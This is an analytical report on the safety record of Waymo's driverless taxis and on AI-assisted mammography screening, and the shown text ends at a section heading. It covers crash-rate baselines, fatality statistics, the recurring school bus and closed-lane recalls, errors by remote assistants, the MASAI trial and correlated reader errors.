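Most of the gap between 95 and 68 percent exists because the two figures measure different outcomes. Waymo's 95 percent covers serious injuries and deaths, while the IIHS's 68 percent includes crashes that only damaged a car. Their results for injury crashes are almost the same, with IIHS finding 81 percent fewer and Waymo 82 percent fewer.

The rates behind those percentages are very different, though. IIHS reports 0.28 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo's cars and 1.49 for human drivers, while Waymo reports 0.67 and 3.77 respectively. Waymo counts every alleged injury in its own crashes and raises the human rate to allow for unreported crashes. For IIHS, Teoh and colleagues usually left out a Waymo crash if someone complained of pain but then left the scene, and they used unadjusted police figures for human drivers. Each method treats Waymo and human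 crashes in roughly the same way, so the ratios are similar.

San Francisco is the exception. Waymo claims 90 percent fewer injury crashes there, but IIHS found 35 percent fewer police-reportable crashes. Comparing injury crashes with police-reportable crashes can't explain all of the gap, and the human baselines may be another reason for it.

| Human injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's baseline | Without the correction for unreported crashes | IIHS |
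|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.36 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.75 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.44 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.28 |

The third column shows Waymo's baseline multiplied by 0.68 to remove the correction. The result is almost exactly the IIHS rate in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but more than three times the IIHS rate in San Francisco. There, IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland, although Waymo was driving mainly in San Francisco itself. Waymo used the streets where its taxis go, and human drivers apparently crash much more often on them. Waymo's baseline is probably fairer in this city, which would mean that IIHS's figure of 35 percent is too low. But the 90 percent figure depends heavily on Waymo's weighting, so IIHS's less favourable result is a useful check on it.

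Teoh and colleagues also found that Waymo's cars crashed with cyclists 19 percent more often than human drivers did, but they based this on only three such crashes. Waymo now has five times the mileage and reports 9 cyclist injury crashes, compared with 65 expected.

### Objections to the comparison

Both studies depend on mileage figures that Waymo supplies, and no federal rule requires operators to publish them. If Waymo overstated its miles, its crash rate would look too low. But its injury rate would match that of human drivers only if it had driven less than a fifth of the miles it claims. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the problem by comparing the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage data. If driverless cars are especially good at avoiding intersection crashes, those crashes should make up a smaller share of their total than of human drivers' total. The results are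 consistent with Waymo's, although a comparison of shares can't show that driverless cars crash less often overall.

IIHS is more independent than Waymo, but its researchers Teoh and Kidd helped write a checklist for studies of this kind with several of the researchers who built Waymo's baselines. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is a peer-reviewed, earlier version of Waymo's comparison, covering 56.7 million miles. Peer reviewers can check the method but not the mileage.

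Infobae reports that critics object to Waymo comparing new cars full of sensors with the average car on the road, because the result may largely reflect automatic emergency braking. Insurance claims partly address this objection. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo. Injury claims were 92 percent less frequent than for drivers in general and 90 percent less frequent than for drivers of the newest cars. Newer cars therefore account for only a small part of the difference.

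The human average also includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so these figures don't directly show whether Waymo is safer than a careful driver. Calculating a crash rate for sober, attentive people would require knowing how many miles they drive, which Waymo says nobody knows. As a rough estimate, if impaired and distracted drivers caused half of all injury crashes while driving few of the miles, the baseline for everyone else would be about 1.9 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's 0.67 would still be 64 percent lower. Impaired and distracted drivers would have to cause 82 percent of injury crashes to bring the baseline for everyone else down to Waymo's level.

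Empty cars also give Waymo an advantage because they have no occupants to injure. In the IIHS sample, 31 of the 64 crashed Waymos were empty. But Waymo counts injuries to people outside its cars, and its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. The 82 percent reduction in airbag deployments suggests that empty cars explain little of the reduction in injuries.

The objection that Waymo's taxis drive in a limited range of conditions is harder to answer. The five cities get no significant snow, and the comparison excludes freeways. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS study were on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 percent of the crashes involving human drivers. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to new cities or to other companies.

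Waymo's cars can request information from a remote worker in unusual situations. Waymo says that an outside audit found this arrangement consistent with industry practice, and that the car remains autonomous. The crash figures measure the software and the remote staff together, so they are good evidence for the service as it now runs, but weaker evidence for a service with far fewer staff per car or for times when the connection to them fails.

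### What the record can show about deaths

NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates that 1.10 people died per 100 million vehicle miles in the United States in 2025. The rate fell to 0.99 in the first quarter of 2026, according to NHTSA. By the rule of three, Waymo would need to drive about 273 million miles without a death to show that its rate is below 1.10 (3 ÷ 1.10 × 100 million), or about 303 million to show that it is below 0.99.

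Waymo's 271.3 million miles are almost enough for the first, but its cars have been involved in fatal crashes. Teoh and colleagues found none up to the end of 2024. *Data*, an Arizona news report based partly on federal records, found one death between June 2025 and May 2026. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo in September 2025 and fell into the road, where another car hit the rider and drove off. Neither count covers January to May 2025, so there may have been other deaths. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports a death in Dallas in August, after the June cutoff and outside the five cities.

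Waymo's software doesn't appear to have caused either death, but both belong in its record because the national rate also includes every death regardless of fault.

At the national rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, about three deaths would be expected in Waymo's 271 million miles. A fleet exactly as dangerous as the average driver would have one or none over that distance about 20 percent of the time, so Waymo's record doesn't show that it is less likely to kill. If it has no deaths beyond the one so far, Waymo would need about 431 million miles in total to show a rate below the national one. It drove 50.7 million miles between the March and June releases, so at that pace it would need more than nine more months.

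Using the IIHS data as the baseline changes the answer. In those data, human drivers were in fatal crashes 2.2 times per 100 million miles, which is higher than the national rate, partly because the figure counts every vehicle in a fatal crash. At that rate, Waymo's mileage would produce six fatal crashes on average, and the chance of one or none would be less than 2 percent. That would be reasonable evidence that Waymo is safer. But if the gap in early 2025 contains one more fatal crash, the chance rises to about 6 percent, which misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Because a single crash could overturn the conclusion, it can't yet support a claim about deaths. Waymo makes no such claim and says it hasn't driven far enough to report deaths separately.

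### Miles driven by earlier software

Waymo combines the miles driven by all its software versions. It argues that vehicle safety researchers often do this, that recent miles make up most of the total, and that splitting the miles by version would make the results less certain. These are fair points for estimating how much harm the service has prevented so far, but a passenger today needs to know how safe the current version is.

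A crash rate averaged over many miles may change little after a bad software update. If Waymo had installed a version with twice the injury crash rate after the 220.6 million miles to March, and driven 10 million miles with it, the combined rate would have risen only from 0.71 to 0.74 injury crashes per million miles.

Subtracting the March figures from the June ones leaves about 27 injury crashes in 50.7 million new miles, or 0.53 per million, somewhat below the earlier average. Late reports could change that rate, and Waymo may have used more than one software version in those three months. Still, the rate suggests that the software in use this spring was no worse than earlier versions at avoiding injuries.

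The same check doesn't work for deaths. Even with no deaths in 50.7 million miles, the upper bound on the death rate would be 5.9 per 100 million miles, more than five times the national average. At the present pace, a version would need more than a year in use to collect 273 million miles of its own. Claims about a new version's risk of death therefore have to rely on miles driven by earlier versions, simulation and tests before release.

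Crash rates from older software are especially hard to apply to a new version when the software learns from examples, because retraining it to handle one situation can change how it behaves in others. Past results still give some reason to trust how Waymo tests updates. Teoh and colleagues note that earlier studies found crash rates 64 percent and 55 percent below those of human drivers, similar to their own 68 percent, even though the software and the areas had changed. This is evidence that Waymo's updates have usually been safe, but it does not establish that the latest one is.

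### Driver assistance that a person must supervise

This evidence does not apply to driver assistance in private cars. Systems such as General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise can do much of the driving, but the driver has to stay alert and be ready to take over at any moment. IIHS warned in 2026 that people's attention lapses during monotonous supervision and that many drivers trust these systems too much. The first problem is the one Mackworth's radar operators had, and the second is automation bias. At 60 mph, a car also travels 88 feet during each second the driver takes to notice that something is wrong.

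The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) gave no crash rates for these driver-assistance systems. Federal reports include crashes involving them, but companies don't have to say how many miles people drive with the assistance switched on, so the reports alone can't show whether it makes driving safer.

More reliable software doesn't necessarily reduce crashes, because the driver supervising it may pay less attention. For example, if a system makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and the driver misses 1 in 100 of these mistakes, the car crashes once every 100,000 miles. If the manufacturer makes the system ten times more reliable but the driver then misses 1 mistake in 10, the crash rate stays the same. That rate is more than twice that of the human drivers in the IIHS study.

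Unlike a driverless taxi, a car with automatic emergency braking leaves all the driving to the person and intervenes only when a collision is seconds away, much as Auto GCAS does in a fighter jet. According to Waymo, automatic emergency braking roughly halves the number of crashes in which a car runs into the one in front.

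## Driverless taxi errors that returned after recalls

Waymo's taxis have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but two of their errors came back after the company installed fixes. The cars drove past school buses stopped for children, and they entered freeway lanes closed for construction. The recall documents describe no collision from either error, so crash rates would not have revealed them.

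Waymo owns its driverless taxis and updates their software wirelessly, so a recall rarely requires taking them to a garage. American law requires a manufacturer to report a safety defect even if it has already repaired every vehicle. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes months after fixing problem* describes a 2025 case in which Waymo recalled 1,212 cars because some had hit chains and gates, although all of them had received a software fix months before. To judge whether an error returned, one therefore has to compare later incidents with the date of the software update, which may be well before the recall.

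### The school bus fault and its repair

American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta approached the right side of a stopped school bus from a side street. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened a federal investigation on 17 October, the car stopped at first. It then drove around the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and down the other side past the stop arm. The agency thought similar incidents had probably happened before, since Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

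Schools had records of other cases in which Waymo cars failed to stop for school buses. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six in Atlanta between May and 11 November. The Austin school district counted 19 from the start of the school year to late November, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school buses* (2025). In one of the Austin cases, a student was still crossing the road.

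*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA on 10 December, describes a fault that the company's engineers identified in October. The software included features to keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a stopped school bus could wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to get out of its way.

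The repair prevented the software from putting this courtesy ahead of staying stopped for a school bus. A Waymo safety committee approved it on 30 October, and the company installed it in stages on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. On 24 November, Topka (2025) asked Waymo on behalf of NHTSA's defects office whether it planned a recall (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Eight days later, Waymo's Safety Board decided to conduct one.

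The August release doesn't explain every case. Atlanta's reports of cars passing buses go back to May, three months before the release, and Waymo dated the first known event from the fault to 22 September. If the May reports are right, the violations must have had at least one other cause, and there was no reason to expect that fixing the August fault would end them. The Therac-25 overdoses also had more than one cause.

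### Violations after the update

Waymo told the Austin district on 5 November that software updates were in place, but the district recorded five more violations by 20 November. In a memo, the district's lawyer concluded that the updates were "clearly not working as intended". The five violations are weak evidence of this, because Waymo was still installing the update until 17 November and some of the cars may have been running the old software. The last of the 12 citations that Waymo linked to the fault in its NHTSA filing came on 14 November.

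The later violations are harder to dismiss. In December, Waymo said the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, but KSAT reports no figures to support the claim. The district wanted the taxis off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. on school days. Waymo refused to suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*.

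The district then offered to help with testing, and in early December it provided a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour session with two Waymo cars. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed (*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). By mid-January, Austin's total was 24 violations.

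Even a perfect result in the parking lot would have proved little. Suppose that each car approached a bus once a minute for four hours, making 480 approaches in total, and never failed. By the rule of three, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.6 percent. Education Week (2026) quotes Waymo's safety chief as saying that the fleet handles thousands of school bus encounters a week. At 2,000 encounters a week, a 0.6 percent failure rate would mean about 12 weekly violations.

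### The remote assistant who answered "No"

One violation after the update is unusually well documented because the bus had exterior cameras. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, in daylight and clear weather, a westbound school bus in Austin stopped in the right lane to pick up students. The bus was flashing its red lights and had extended both stop arms. An empty Waymo was travelling east on the same street.

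1. The Waymo stopped, before any other vehicle did.
2. Three human-driven vehicles passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it.
3. The Waymo's software sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another human-driven vehicle passed the bus, this time in the eastbound lane beside the Waymo.
5. The assistant replied "No".
6. The Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and a human-driven vehicle behind it did the same.

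The car was in the safest available position until a person gave it false information. If it had waited for the bus to fold in its stop arms, it would have complied with the law without any help. The person meant to be the safeguard caused the violation, but the system's design also contributed by letting one person's mistake override a correct stop.

The NTSB has not yet explained why the remote assistant got it wrong. The cause could have been a poor view, a badly presented question or haste, and each would need a different fix. The task is also hard for people to do well because, like the operators Bainbridge described, remote assistants get the cases the software can't settle, and they have to judge a street without being there.

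A remote assistant can reduce one kind of error while adding another. If the software asked for help in 1 of every 50 school bus encounters, and assistants wrongly told the car to go in 1 of every 100 replies, their mistakes alone would cause a violation in 1 of every 5,000 encounters. A fleet with 2,000 encounters a week would average one such violation every two and a half weeks. A better driving model would not reduce these violations unless it also asked for help less often.

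Waymo could make this arrangement safer by letting assistants add caution freely but making it harder to remove. For example, it could require two people to agree before a car leaves a possible school bus stop. Their errors would not be fully independent, since both would be looking at the same pictures, but an unnecessary wait usually lasts only a minute or two. Aircraft collision-avoidance systems involve a similar trade-off, because a needless climb does much less harm than failing to climb when necessary.

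Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally that morning. School Transportation News reports that Austin's buses record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, down from 10,000 to 12,000 before the district fitted cameras and drivers began to receive citations. Half a year at the current rate is about 3,500 passes, and Waymo's 24 violations by mid-January are about 0.7 percent of that. Waymo's cars therefore did better than human drivers only if they made up more than 0.7 percent of the traffic that met stopped buses. Without that share, these counts don't show whether Waymo did better or worse.

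### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether the company's remedy had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo finished installing the update. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the same statement from the agency's document. NHTSA is still investigating what caused the incidents and whether the remedy was adequate.

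Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the document keeps the agency's total confidential and lists only eight citations from Austin. Schools in Atlanta and Austin had recorded 25 incidents by 20 November 2025, nearly all of them before the update was complete. If NHTSA's count includes these, it must also include more than 20 later ones for most to have come after the update. Austin had added only five by mid-January, so the agency probably knows of many that never made the news.

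The update may still have reduced the weekly number of incidents, even if most incidents came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo replaced it, whereas almost a year passed between the update and the recall query, including about 40 weeks of school. If the weekly number had stayed the same, about 82 percent of incidents (40 ÷ 49) would have come after the update. If 60 percent did, the weekly number would have fallen by about two-thirds. This calculation assumes that NHTSA counted incidents from the whole period, which it may not have done, and the size of the fleet also changed.

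Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. If this is correct and Austin kept enforcing the law in the same way, the lack of citations is good evidence of progress. Austin recorded roughly one violation per school week between late November and mid-January. At that rate, it would have recorded about 20 more in the 20 or so school weeks from April to early November.

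Citations are an incomplete measure, though, because a car can pass a bus without receiving one, as happened on 22 September in an event Waymo found through its own monitoring. The wording of Waymo's reply also suggests that citations continued until about March, some four months after the November 2025 update. Most plausibly, that update was not enough by itself and later changes helped.

### Closed freeway lanes

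Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes in the spring, and the error returned twice after the company took corrective action. In the table below, the dates up to June come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo amended on 2 July. The autumn dates come from Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026), which cites the later recall documents, and from The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

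| Date in 2026 | Incidents | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars drive past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix | Restricts freeway driving until it has improved how the cars respond to closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Restricts freeway driving again |
| June | | Recalls 3,871 cars, installs new software from 16 to 29 June and begins returning to freeways on 25 June |
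| 1 October to 6 November | Eight closed-lane incidents | |
| 9 November | Three more | Halts freeway trips nationwide the following week, after a ban in California |
| 19 November | | Files a recall of 4,488 cars, with no final remedy |

According to Waymo, some cars in May failed to recognise construction zones or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. A passenger told CBS News that his taxi sped through a construction zone that month with police chasing it, and remembered telling his fiancée, "We're dead" (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). The June software was meant to correct both faults, and it also made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone. Waymo gave its remote assistants more ability to help cars that still entered one.

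The incidents clustered, with five on 19 April and seven on 18 May, as expected from a common-cause failure. The average number of incidents per mile can therefore greatly understate the danger that one confusing closure poses to a fleet.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways in November, calling its driverless freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering active work zones. According to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, the department described three such entries in Burlingame, south of San Francisco, and a Waymo that tried to drive around a highway patrol car during a traffic break. Rivers adds that the Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder while officers were creating a rolling roadblock.

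Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn incidents. It is still unclear whether the faults it tried to repair in June caused these incidents. The June recall covered only Waymo's fifth-generation driving system, but the November recall also covers the sixth, so the newer system apparently has a similar weakness.

Waymo is keeping its cars off freeways for now, which reliably prevents them from entering closed freeway lanes. Regulators used the same approach when they had hospitals stop routine treatment with the Therac-25. Waymo also restricted where its cars could drive after one entered a flooded road in Texas. According to NHTSA, that interim measure added weather limits and changed the cars' maps while engineers worked on a permanent remedy. But a restriction works only while it is in place. Waymo restricted freeway driving in April and again in May, and each time the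 error returned after the company relaxed the limits.

### Why repairing one case at a time is difficult

A conventional program might contain an instruction to stay still while a bus's stop arm is out. If the instruction is wrong, an engineer can correct it and check the parts of the program that depend on it. A learned driving system gets much of its behaviour from examples of driving, so there may be no single instruction to correct. Engineers can add examples and retrain the system, change how it weighs competing goals, or put a fixed rule on top, but any of these can change what the car does in other situations.

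The school bus fault shows how a change in one part of the software can expose a problem in another. Suppose that the software compares two penalties. Driving past the bus costs 30, and staying still costs 50 multiplied by the estimated probability that the car is blocking the bus. If the estimate is 0.2, staying costs 10, so the car stays. If a new prediction model raises the estimate to 0.7, staying costs 35 and the car drives on, even though nobody has changed the penalty for passing a bus. (These numbers are invented, and the real software is far more complicated.)

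An engineer could solve this by raising the penalty for passing the bus from 30 to 100. The car would then wait, but it might also stay stopped when a police officer waved it past a broken-down bus. The June freeway remedy involved a similar choice because it gave construction zones more weight relative to other hazards. The weight must be high enough to keep the car from driving in among the workers, but too high a weight could make it brake sharply for a stray cone in fast traffic.

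Road closures also vary more than any list of past incidents can cover. The cars drove past signs on ramps in Phoenix and between cones in the Bay Area, and in November one encountered a moving police roadblock. A fix that handles every recorded closure may still fail on one arranged differently. Faulty fixes are also common in conventional software, but engineers there can more often trace which situations a change affects.

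Waymo's other November recall addressed another error that could make a stopped car move too soon, this time when a person was directing traffic. It followed a collision in which a Waymo had obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Waymo finished the update on 6 November, about two weeks before it announced the recall. The school bus repair would not have helped, although both errors concern when a car should stay stopped.

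### Testing a fix before release

Developers of driverless cars usually begin by replaying the recorded incident in simulation with the new software. They then vary it, for instance by moving the bus, changing its lights or adding a child who steps out late. They also rerun many unrelated situations to check whether the repair has broken anything. They may then test the software on a closed course and on public roads with a safety driver. After that, they install it on part of the fleet before the rest.

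In its filing on the school bus fault, Waymo reported that it had successfully validated the software change and installed it over 12 days, but did not describe the tests. Installation began six days after the safety committee's decision, although the engineers had developed the change earlier in October. A quick release was reasonable because cars running the old software were still passing school buses, and a delay would have led to more violations. But it also left less time to find rare failures on real streets.

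A repair can pass these tests and still leave the service unsafe if the tests don't include everyone involved in the decision. Software that stopped correctly and sent an assistant a sensible question would have done well in a simulation of the events of 12 January. To catch the assistant's error beforehand, Waymo would have had to show real assistants the kind of images they see during a shift and measure how often they answered wrongly. The test would also need many ordinary scenes, because people who know that every picture contains a school bus will miss fewer buses than they would on a normal shift.

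### What a measured recurrence rate would require

Counting incidents shows that an error came back but not how often. A recurrence rate also requires the number of times the cars met the same situation, including all the times they handled it properly. If $k_0$ is the number of violations in $n_0$ encounters before a fix, and $k_1$ is the number in $n_1$ encounters afterwards, the share of the original problem that remains is

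$$R = \frac{k_1/n_1}{k_0/n_0}$$

A value of 0.1 would mean the fix removed 90 percent of the violations, and a value of 1 would mean it removed none.

NHTSA requested most of the necessary data in a letter to Waymo on 3 December, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). The agency asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which software version it was running at each incident and when it had requested remote help. With those answers, investigators could calculate a separate incident rate for each version and distinguish software errors from wrong replies by remote assistants.

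They would also have to find violations in the same way before and after the fix. Once the investigation began in October 2025, schools, journalists and Waymo had more reason to look for violations, so the later count may be higher partly because people missed fewer. Reviewing a random sample of the cars' recordings from both periods would avoid this problem and also catch violations involving buses that had no cameras.

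Waymo could measure this error within a few months and publish the result, though it may need hundreds of millions of miles to prove anything about deaths. Suppose that its cars committed 20 violations in 18,000 encounters during the nine weeks before the update, a rate of about 1.1 per 1,000. By the rule of three, showing that the update had cut this rate by 90 percent would take about 27,000 encounters without a violation. At 2,000 encounters a week, the cars would reach that number in less than 14 weeks of school.

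Errors at closed lanes are harder to measure, because Waymo would need to know how many closures its cars passed correctly, and a car doesn't record a closure it fails to recognise. Lists of planned roadworks could supply part of that number. The eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November might be an improvement on the spring if the cars were passing many more closures by then, or the June software might have made very little difference. Waymo can't settle this from its present driving, because its cars are staying off the freeways and a month without a closed-lane incident there wouldn't show whether the software works.

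## Reading mammograms with AI

Reading screening mammograms is a monitoring task, like watching a radar screen for submarines. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes radiologists who interpret hundreds of images a week, most of which show no cancer. Since rare signals are easy to miss, many programmes have two radiologists read each examination independently. Even with double reading, the German programme detected only about 70 to 72 percent of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

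Many of the cancers a screening programme misses are found later as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening found nothing and before the next one is due. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* reports that these make up around 30 percent of cancers in screened women. Some grew quickly after the screening, some could not be seen on a mammogram, and radiologists overlooked the rest. No reader could have caught the first two kinds, but two large, randomly chosen groups should have similar numbers of them, so a difference in the groups' interval cancer rates reflects how well the images were read.

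### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported its main result. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, which determined how radiologists read it. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, describe the rule:

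- With a score of 1 to 7, one radiologist read the images without any marks from the AI.
- With a score of 8 or 9, one radiologist read them with the AI's marks on suspicious areas.
- With a score of 10, two radiologists read them, both with the marks.

Radiologists recalled women for further tests if their risk was in the top 1 percent, except in cases of obvious false alarm. The AI determined how much human attention each examination received, but the radiologists decided which women to recall.

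The detection rates below come from *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects clinicians' performance. Sensitivity here means the share of cancers that screening detected (not the $d'$ of signal detection theory), and specificity means the share of women without cancer whom it cleared.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
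| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 percent. If double reading takes 200 readings per 100 examinations, the AI group needed about 112, so about 12 examinations in 100 had a second reader.

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is at most slightly worse than the old one. The researchers would accept AI-supported reading if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20 percent higher. The measured rate was 12 percent lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher, so AI-supported reading narrowly passed. In absolute terms, The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives a range from 0.70 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women to 0.28 more.

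The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. If the two methods were equally good, a difference of 12 percent or more would occur by chance about 41 percent of the time. A Barcelona radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) called the difference a clinically relevant improvement, which is more than the data support. He also noted that the trial covered one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and that its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced.

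The improvement in sensitivity is statistically more certain but harder to interpret. AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, while interval cancers fell by only 0.21 per 1,000. Even if the true reduction were 0.70, the favourable end of the confidence interval, half of the extra cancers would not otherwise have been diagnosed before the next screening. Finding them early may have helped those women, but some of the cancers may never have caused harm (overdiagnosis). MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, so its results don't show which effect is larger.

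At least one radiologist read every examination in MASAI, and could find a cancer that the AI had scored as low risk or dismiss a false alarm. The trial compared two ways of organising radiologists, one of which used AI to decide which examinations a second radiologist should read, so it also does not show that AI is enough by itself.

### AI reading without a radiologist

Researchers can test AI alone without risk to patients by running it on examinations that radiologists have already read. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test of a Google system on mammograms from 115,973 women at five British screening services. The researchers, several of whom work for Google, followed the women's records for 39 months and counted every cancer diagnosed in that time, including those found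 at the next screening three years later. The AI flagged 54.1 percent of these cancers and the first radiologist 43.7 percent. Both figures look low because many of the cancers were invisible or barely visible at the original screening.

The AI also raised more false alarms. It recalled 6.5 percent of the women, compared with 5.5 percent for the first reader, and flagged 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.54. For every 1,000 women, that is 10 more recalls and 1.8 more cancers flagged. The tradeoff was better for women attending for the first time, who have no earlier images to compare. The AI recalled 7.1 percent of them, compared with 11.8 percent for the first reader, and flagged slightly more cancers.

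If the AI had replaced both radiologists, it would have missed about 76 of the 876 cancers they found in routine screening, since it flagged 91.3 percent of them. It also flagged about 84 interval cancers and 198 cancers that doctors found at the next screening, but it marked the exact location in only 58 percent of the interval cancers and 53 percent of the others. If those shares hold throughout, about 154 of these later cancers had a correct mark that could have led a doctor to them. The AI might still find more cancers than the two radiologists, but by a much smaller margin than its score suggests, and nobody can tell from old records how many of the later cancers a recall would have confirmed.

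Sossavi and colleagues cite a result for AI alone from ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of 55,581 women that used AI during routine screening. AI would have detected 4.43 cancers per 1,000, compared with 4.50 for two radiologists, and recalled 1.55 percent of women instead of 2.93 percent. Radiologists also read all of these examinations, so neither study cleared anyone based on the AI's reading alone.

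The Google system did much worse when it first ran live. From late 2023, Kelly and colleagues fed it 9,266 new examinations from 12 London sites without showing anyone the results. They had used data about eight years old to set the threshold score for recalling a woman. In the first two weeks, the AI would have recalled 11.3 percent of women at one service and 12.3 percent at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8 and 5.3 percent. The researchers raised the threshold, and the AI's rates fell to 6.7 and 10 percent. The AI still ranked suspicious images well, but its scores had risen. Newer mammography machines were probably one reason, because in the older data the AI had recalled 10.9 percent of women imaged on one newer model and 6.3 percent of those imaged on its predecessor.

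This is a common-cause failure, since one wrong threshold affects every woman screened until someone corrects it. The programme can spot excess recalls within days. If the threshold drifted the other way, the system would miss cancers, and the programme might not find out for a year or more.

An AI can read mammograms without radiologists only if it receives the images. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes GEMINI, a study in Aberdeen in which a software timeout kept the images of 4,992 women, 29 percent of the total, from reaching the AI. The AI rejected another 1,260 examinations because they fell outside its intended use. Radiologists read all of these as usual, which would not have been possible in a clinic that had dismissed its radiologists.

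### Independent, shared and copied errors

Two readers are most useful when they miss different cancers. Suppose that a person misses 20 percent of cancers and a machine misses 40 percent. The share that both miss is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{machine misses}) \times P(\text{person misses} \mid \text{machine misses})$$

If the errors are independent, the person misses 20 percent of the cancers the machine misses, so the pair misses 0.4 × 0.2 = 8 percent of all cancers. If the same subtle cancers are hard for both to detect, the person's 20 percent may all be among the machine's 40 percent, and the pair then misses 20 percent, the same as the person would alone. If the person clears every mammogram the machine doesn't flag, the pair misses 40 percent, twice as many as the person would alone.

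Radiologists and AI miss some of the same cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* tested an AI system on Norwegian data. The system's newer version gave the highest risk score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 44.5 percent of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a negative screening and the next one. If interval cancers make up 30 percent of the total, about 17 percent of all cancers were missed by both the radiologists and the AI (0.30 × 0.555). In total, the AI failed to give the top score to about 21 percent of cancers, so if the errors were independent, both would have missed the same cancer only about 6 percent of the time (0.30 × 0.21). Part of the excess is cancers that nobody could have seen on the images.

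The older version gave the top score to 87.1 percent of the cancers found at screening and 45.0 percent of the interval cancers. The update helped the AI flag more of the cancers that radiologists were already finding, but not more of those they missed. A more accurate AI therefore doesn't guarantee better results when radiologists and the AI work together.

### When people overrule the AI

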